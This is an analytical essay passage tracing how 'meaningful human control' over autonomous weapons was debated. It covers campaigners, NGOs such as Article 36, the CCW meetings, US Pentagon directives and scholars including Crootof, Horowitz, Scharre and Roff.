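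The agreement did not extend to a ban. Only Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan called for one. Wareham's ten countries included Britain, which had openly opposed a ban a year earlier, and the United States kept its own phrase, "appropriate" human judgment. Governments could accept "meaningful human control" without giving up any weapon, especially since the German delegation was still asking what it meant. Matthew Waxman, a legal scholar who opposed a ban, warned the meeting that the phrase could call into doubt many weapons already in service.

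### A ban, and what it was for

In 2013 and 2014 the Campaign organised mainly around a ban, though people often describe meaningful human control as its central demand. Organisations joined by supporting a ban, and the Campaign's statements to the Human Rights Council and the CCW asked for one. When the Campaign stated a positive principle for the treaty to enshrine, it said that a human being must always make the decision to use violent force against another human being. Human Rights Watch (2013) had written almost the same thing in a letter of 14 May, and the Campaign repeated it in its releases of 28 May and 13 November. This principle is closer to what ICRAC's members had been saying since 2010 than to Article 36's formula.

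The Campaign linked human control to its call for a ban. Wareham told the CCW on 13 May 2014 that the Campaign wanted a ban "to ensure there is always human control over targeting and attack decisions". After the meeting, Reaching Critical Will wrote in *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* that a ban was necessary to retain meaningful human control. On 1 July, WILPF wrote that the Campaign believed there must be no weapons without meaningful human control and wanted an international prohibition.

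The common description is much more accurate for Article 36. In a November 2013 statement to the CCW, it asked states to define meaningful human control and negotiate new rules to ensure it. The statement did not use the word "ban". In its *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems* (2014), Article 36 said its main concern was that states might develop weapons that would operate without such control. A later Article 36 text, *Need for meaningful human control over weapons highlighted by AI experts*, argued that every use of weapons should be subject to meaningful human control and called for a pre-emptive ban "as part of the Campaign". Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, credit Article 36, rather than the Campaign, with putting the phrase at the centre of the debate.

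The Campaign's ban on weapons that attack "without meaningful human control" would cover more or fewer weapons depending on what "meaningful" meant, and the Campaign was still asking the CCW to work that out.

Campaigners first used the phrase to define the weapons they wanted banned, and between 2016 and 2019 they began to demand meaningful human control itself. In April 2016, Human Rights Watch argued in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* that requiring human control would solve many of the problems the weapons raised, though it still asked for prohibitions. In 2018, Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed a binding treaty to ensure meaningful human control, while Human Rights Watch was still using the phrase to define the weapons and calling for a pre-emptive ban. The Campaign itself changed its approach in November 2019, when it published *Key Elements of a Treaty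 on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which put a general obligation to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force ahead of the prohibitions.

The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, says it wants new international law to keep human control over the use of force. In 2026 its most immediate demand was that governments begin negotiating that law. It titled its report on the CCW expert group's meeting in Geneva, held from 31 August to 4 September, "Nothing less than negotiations".

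## Whether the phrase meant a ban or a standard

The Campaign wanted a treaty banning a type of weapon, and it used "meaningful human control" to describe which weapons it meant. The NGO Article 36 supported the ban but wanted the treaty to start with a duty on states to keep people in control of every attack. Any weapon that made this impossible would then be unlawful. How much such a treaty would prohibit depends on what counts as control, and people were already using the phrase in two different senses at the CCW's first meeting on the subject in May 2014.

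### The duty and the prohibition

On the first day of that meeting, Boillot (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014*, asked states for a new treaty with "a positive obligation for meaningful human control over individual attacks", meaning a legal duty to ensure such control. By accepting this duty, she said, states would also prohibit weapons that operate without the necessary control. She thought existing law already implied such control and that the treaty would make it explicit.

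Human Rights Watch wanted a more familiar kind of treaty. Two days later, it urged the CCW's members to treat their own protocol on blinding lasers as a precedent (Human Rights Watch, 2014), and the following April it asked for "a new CCW Protocol VI banning fully autonomous weapons" (Human Rights Watch, 2015). But a ban on autonomous weapons has to specify how little human supervision makes a weapon autonomous, which *Losing Humanity* had left open. Both kinds of treaty therefore need a standard of control, but they use it differently.

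| | Ban on a named weapon | Duty to keep control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the treaty must define | "Fully autonomous weapon", including how much supervision takes a weapon out of the category | "Meaningful human control" and "individual attack" |
| What it leaves open | How armies use weapons that fall just outside the definition | Whether states may build and sell weapons that an army could use with or without control |
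| A sentry robot with a manual and an automatic mode | Legal or illegal as a whole | Legal to own, but an attack in automatic mode may be unlawful |
| What a government has to explain | Why its weapon falls outside the definition | How people control each attack, whatever the weapon |

The prohibition does not follow automatically from the duty, as Boillot's phrase "and by doing so" suggests it does. A duty to keep attacks under human control makes uncontrolled attacks unlawful, but it makes a weapon unlawful only if no army could ever use it under control. The rule of distinction already works this way, which is why Schmitt could say that Iraq's inaccurate Scud missiles were lawful against troops in open desert. A drone that can search a province for a week can also search one field for two minutes while its commander watches, and a government could say that it kept the drone only for short,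 supervised searches.

In its memorandum for the meeting, the NGO Article 36 asked for both the legal requirement and an explicit prohibition of weapons that operate without meaningful human control over individual attacks. Even with both in the treaty, states would have to agree on what counted as meaningful human control before they could agree on which weapons were prohibited.

### Two readings in May 2014

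Nash (2014), the NGO's director, gave the stricter account in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*. He said that the law requires human commanders to judge the legality of each attack, and that a human must always make this judgement. In his view, future weapons might affect how commanders reach their decisions, but should not make the decisions for them. He also said it was not enough to ask whether a weapon could be used in compliance with distinction, proportionality and precaution.

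Nash based his argument for this on the "principles of humanity" that underlie the law of war and human rights law, and drew on what Asaro had told the delegates about ethics the day before. He said these principles "can be seen to require" that people engage in "deliberative moral reasoning" about every attack. He concluded that states should prohibit attacks made without such reasoning, along with any weapon that rules it out, and that they would probably need a new treaty to do so. His reading of the principles is the doubtful step, since he claimed only that they can be read this way. A government that thinks the law concerns only who gets killed and why will read them differently, and Nash gave it little reason to change its view.

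Nash did not say that a person must choose every target. He might have accepted a shell that finds its own tank if the commander had considered that particular attack, but he would not have accepted a weapon that goes from one attack to the next by itself, however accurate.

On the looser reading, which UNIDIR described in 2014, control can come beforehand, from designing a system well and making sure that it works reliably and predictably, with nobody in the loop for each attack. Charli Carpenter reported that an American delegate at the May meeting went further, implying that people would of course control autonomous weapons because people program them. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof cites Carpenter's report in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016), along with a reply that Gubrud gave a journalist two years after the meeting. He said that someone who has programmed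 a machine may be satisfied with its decisions, "but you are not controlling it when it makes those decisions".

Crootof imagined three states that all support meaningful human control and could all sign the same treaty. State X requires informed human approval of everything the weapon does, State Y requires only that an operator can watch and veto, and State Z considers the original programming enough. She wrote that advocates of a ban favour State X's view, because it allows essentially only semi-autonomous weapons, and she cited Nash as an example. Nash was slightly less strict than State X, since he spoke of attacks and not of every action.

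Horowitz and Scharre worked out the looser reading most fully in 2015. They looked at how people already control weapons, and noted that at least 30 countries had guns or missiles that automatically defend ships, vehicles or bases under human supervision. Commanders set the rules of engagement and decide when to switch such a system on, and an operator watches it and can turn it off. Horowitz and Scharre counted this as meaningful control even though nobody approves each shot. Their definition also requires testing and training, which fit this reading because both come before any attack.

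They separated this from the question of what the phrase would add to the law. Some people saw meaningful human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that they can comply with the existing rules. Others, whom they called "maximalist", saw it as a further rule, under which a weapon could be illegal even if it complied with all the others. Horowitz and Scharre asked the maximalists what problem would remain with such a weapon, and found three possible answers:

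- Nobody might be accountable if the weapon malfunctioned and hit the wrong target.
- Some decisions in war are moral judgements, which people ought to make themselves.
- A weapon that is legal while it works could attack a large number of wrong targets once it fails.

Nash's argument depends mainly on the claim about moral judgement. Accountability is a weaker reason than it looks, because human control might not provide it. Crootof described an operator who makes an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon, which then unexpectedly does something that would be a serious violation of the law. Nobody acted wilfully, so nobody is liable under international criminal law. She proposed making states pay compensation for such "war torts".

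The NGO was less settled than Nash's remarks suggest. In a memorandum it handed out at the same meeting, it asked how far computer programming could "augment or enable 'human' control". The inverted commas around "human" suggest scepticism, but the memorandum left the question open. Two years later, in their paper for the CCW, Roff and Moyes put predictable, reliable and transparent technology first among the elements of human control, and described mechanisms of control before, during and after the fighting. They wrote that timely intervention might come from "another system, process, or human", and that "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds, which are too short for a person to act in, to days. They still wanted human control over attacks, but a supporter of the looser reading could find a good deal to quote in their paper.

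### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States had its own formula five months before the NGO did. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomy, *DoDD 3000.09*, required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" even for weapons that, by the definition the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) quoted at the time, need no human intervention after activation. Any judgment about such a weapon therefore has to come from the people who design it, test it and switch it on. American policy had adopted this looser reading before anyone at the CCW discussed it.

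"Judgment" is also a weaker requirement than "control", and UNIDIR called it "more passive". A person can judge that an attack is right without being able to affect what happens next. The directive applies to "the use of force" without mentioning individual attacks, and its central sentence is about how engineers must design the weapon.

The American policy works through approvals. Suppose the US Army wants a drone that flies over a front line and destroys any tank it recognises. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (January 2023) requires three senior officials to approve the drone before formal development starts, and three to approve it again before troops receive it. The drone needs a new review if the army substantially changes the algorithm, the kind of target or the place of use, but nobody has to approve the attack on each tank. Under the NGO's rule, those approvals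 would not count as control over an attack years later, and a commander would have to judge the attack itself.

Both policies call for limits on the time and area of an attack. The 2023 directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator. But it sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends to search a whole province for a week can satisfy it.

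The Pentagon's directive does not require senior review for guns that defend bases and crewed ships against incoming missiles if an operator supervises them. Most campaigners would have exempted these guns too, on the grounds that they were "automatic", while the Pentagon calls them autonomous and waives the review. The directive does not cover mines, which were the NGO's starting point.

Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the new text repeated the old sentence about "appropriate levels" and missed a chance to clear up its ambiguity. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the president signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would keep such a quick revision from endangering American and allied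 troops.

One problem for the revision is that a weapon's category depends on how the armed forces intend to use it. The 2023 directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no mode in which they are "intended" to work autonomously. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) says that some weapons that could operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine.

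The Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June 2026 that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Autonomous weapon systems would have to allow for human supervision, intervention and manual control, send their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they chose targets. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Even with these additions, the standard would be close to having a person on the loop, who can stop an attack but need not start it. It would not require the positive action that the NGO asked for in April 2013.

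None of these differences comes from the word "meaningful". In its May 2014 memorandum, Article 36 invited states to reaffirm "meaningful (or sufficient or appropriate) human control", and it listed "appropriate" and "human judgement" among the terms for the same or similar concepts. It had criticised this vocabulary in 2012 for leaving the American government's options open. Article 36 was fairly willing to give up the word "meaningful", but it asked states to accept that human control is required, that it must be more than a formality, and that it applies to individual attacks. The Pentagon's formula has no equivalent of the requirement about individual attacks.

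### The charge of vagueness

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition the phrase risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". It would seem to settle the argument while only shifting it to what "meaningful" means, and it could lead to bad policy if it became embedded in international discussions. In the report of the CCW's 2015 meeting, which Crootof quotes, the chairman recorded that several governments also found the concept "too vague, subjective and unclear". The report also records the view that the concept might be useful as policy but should not become a legal criterion, because it would make the law on targeting ambiguous.

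UNIDIR had already said in 2014 that the phrase perhaps did not need a precise definition, because treaties on the law of war also use "unnecessary suffering" and "indiscriminate effects" without defining them. Crootof developed the point, noting that states often agree on a principle first and argue about its content later. They endorsed the right to life, for example, while disagreeing about abortion and capital punishment. In her view, a vague rule can forbid the extremes immediately and leave room for unforeseen technology. She also doubted that a list of components would end the argument. If states adopted Horowitz and Scharre's definition, she thought they would argue about "informed", "sufficient" and "properly trained" instead, though more productively.

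Her main example weakens her case a little. Campaigners against landmines said that the existing rule on indiscriminate weapons already prohibited them, and the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not inherently unlawful. The rule was too vague to settle the matter, and the campaigners got their prohibition only from a treaty that named the weapon. Similarly, the CCW's full title refers to weapons that may have "indiscriminate effects", but its protocols deal with particular weapons one by one. If meaningful human control became a rule like the one on indiscriminate weapons, it would probably rule out the roaming killer robot that no state defends and leave most real weapons in dispute.

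In its 2015 interventions, *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons*, the NGO Article 36 invited states that found the concept too vague to push for focused work on it. That November, Article 36 (2015) said it was surprised to hear this complaint from states that also promised their weapons would always be under human control. It said these states should be able to explain how they ensured such control, which would help define the limits of acceptable autonomy. They could then start to outline a treaty against weapons beyond those limits.

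This argument is hard for Britain to answer, because its ministers had promised human control and could not say what it meant. It has less force against the United States, which had promised judgment. It is also doubtful that explanations from states would lead to a prohibition. Horowitz and Scharre had done more or less what the NGO asked by examining how people control the weapons that armies already use, and they arrived at a standard that many autonomous weapons could meet. States that base the standard on their own practice are unlikely to choose one that condemns that practice.

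UNIDIR also considered two replacements for the phrase. The first was to ask only whether a weapon would predictably comply with existing law, which engineers can at least partly test. But this assumes that the law already covers every ethical concern, and the result depends on what the programmers count as compliance. UNIDIR's example was an algorithm that classes every male between 15 and 45 as a combatant. The second replacement was to require that a human being intend each killing. States would then have to say whose intention counts and whether a programmer's is enough, and the two readings of "control" differ on the same question. UNIDIR thought the broader phrase could include both ideas, and concluded that it was "an approach" to discussing the problem and not "a solution".

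Crootof accepted the vagueness of "meaningful human control" provided that distinction, proportionality and precautions were treated as minimum requirements, and that states rejected any definition that put soldiers or civilians at greater risk for the sake of control. In her example, a commander can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a crewed bomber. If a rule about control favoured the bomber, more people might die on both sides.

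Under Crootof's condition, meaningful human control can add to the protection of civilians but never override it. The condition would therefore allow an autonomous weapon that proved safer for civilians than any alternative, while Nash's rule would forbid it. Asaro had considered the same choice in 2012 and decided that people should make the decision to kill even if the weapon was safer.

### Processes and rules

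Heather Roff, who had developed the concept with Moyes, wrote in 2024 that politicians, academics and campaigners had all misunderstood it. In her article for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she argued that control had always meant "a set of processes and rules" that people create and govern, not physical control over a weapon, since nobody has physical control over a stone after it leaves the sling. In her view, people who insist on a human hand on the trigger end up preferring an unguided mortar to a more accurate system that would do less harm.

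Roff thought the American formula, "appropriate human judgment", and the British NGO's, "meaningful human control", were "essentially saying the same thing", as she had already argued in a paper for the CCW in December 2016. The US Law of War Manual places the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons, because a weapon cannot have duties, and campaigners agree. American doctrine also uses the terms "positive control", which assures that forces carry out their orders, and "negative control", which prevents unauthorised use. Both are matters of organisation. She thought the remaining dispute was over which tasks a commander may delegate.

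Roff is right that the NGO never asked for a person to pull the trigger for every shot. Its April 2013 paper allowed one attack to include several targets. But hardly anyone had asked for the kind of physical control she rejects. Asaro and Nash wanted a person to think about each attack and decide on it. An army can require that without anyone steering the weapon, but a well-run procurement process does not provide it. Nash's remarks are also better evidence of what the NGO meant in 2014 than Roff's recollection, because he was speaking for it at the time and she was writing ten years later.

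In Roff's own example, an aircraft flies to a set of coordinates, assesses the threats there, chooses a munition, fires an air-to-air missile and returns home. She thought this could be completely permissible under either formula. That is plausible under the Pentagon's formula if senior officials have approved the aircraft and its commander uses it with care. Under the NGO's 2013 requirements, the commander would also need to know why a specific object had been suggested as a target, and somebody would have to take a positive action to start the attack. The commander knows the coordinates and has ordered the flight. Whether that is enough depends on whether the flight and the missile launch count as one attack, which Roff's processes and rules would still have to settle.
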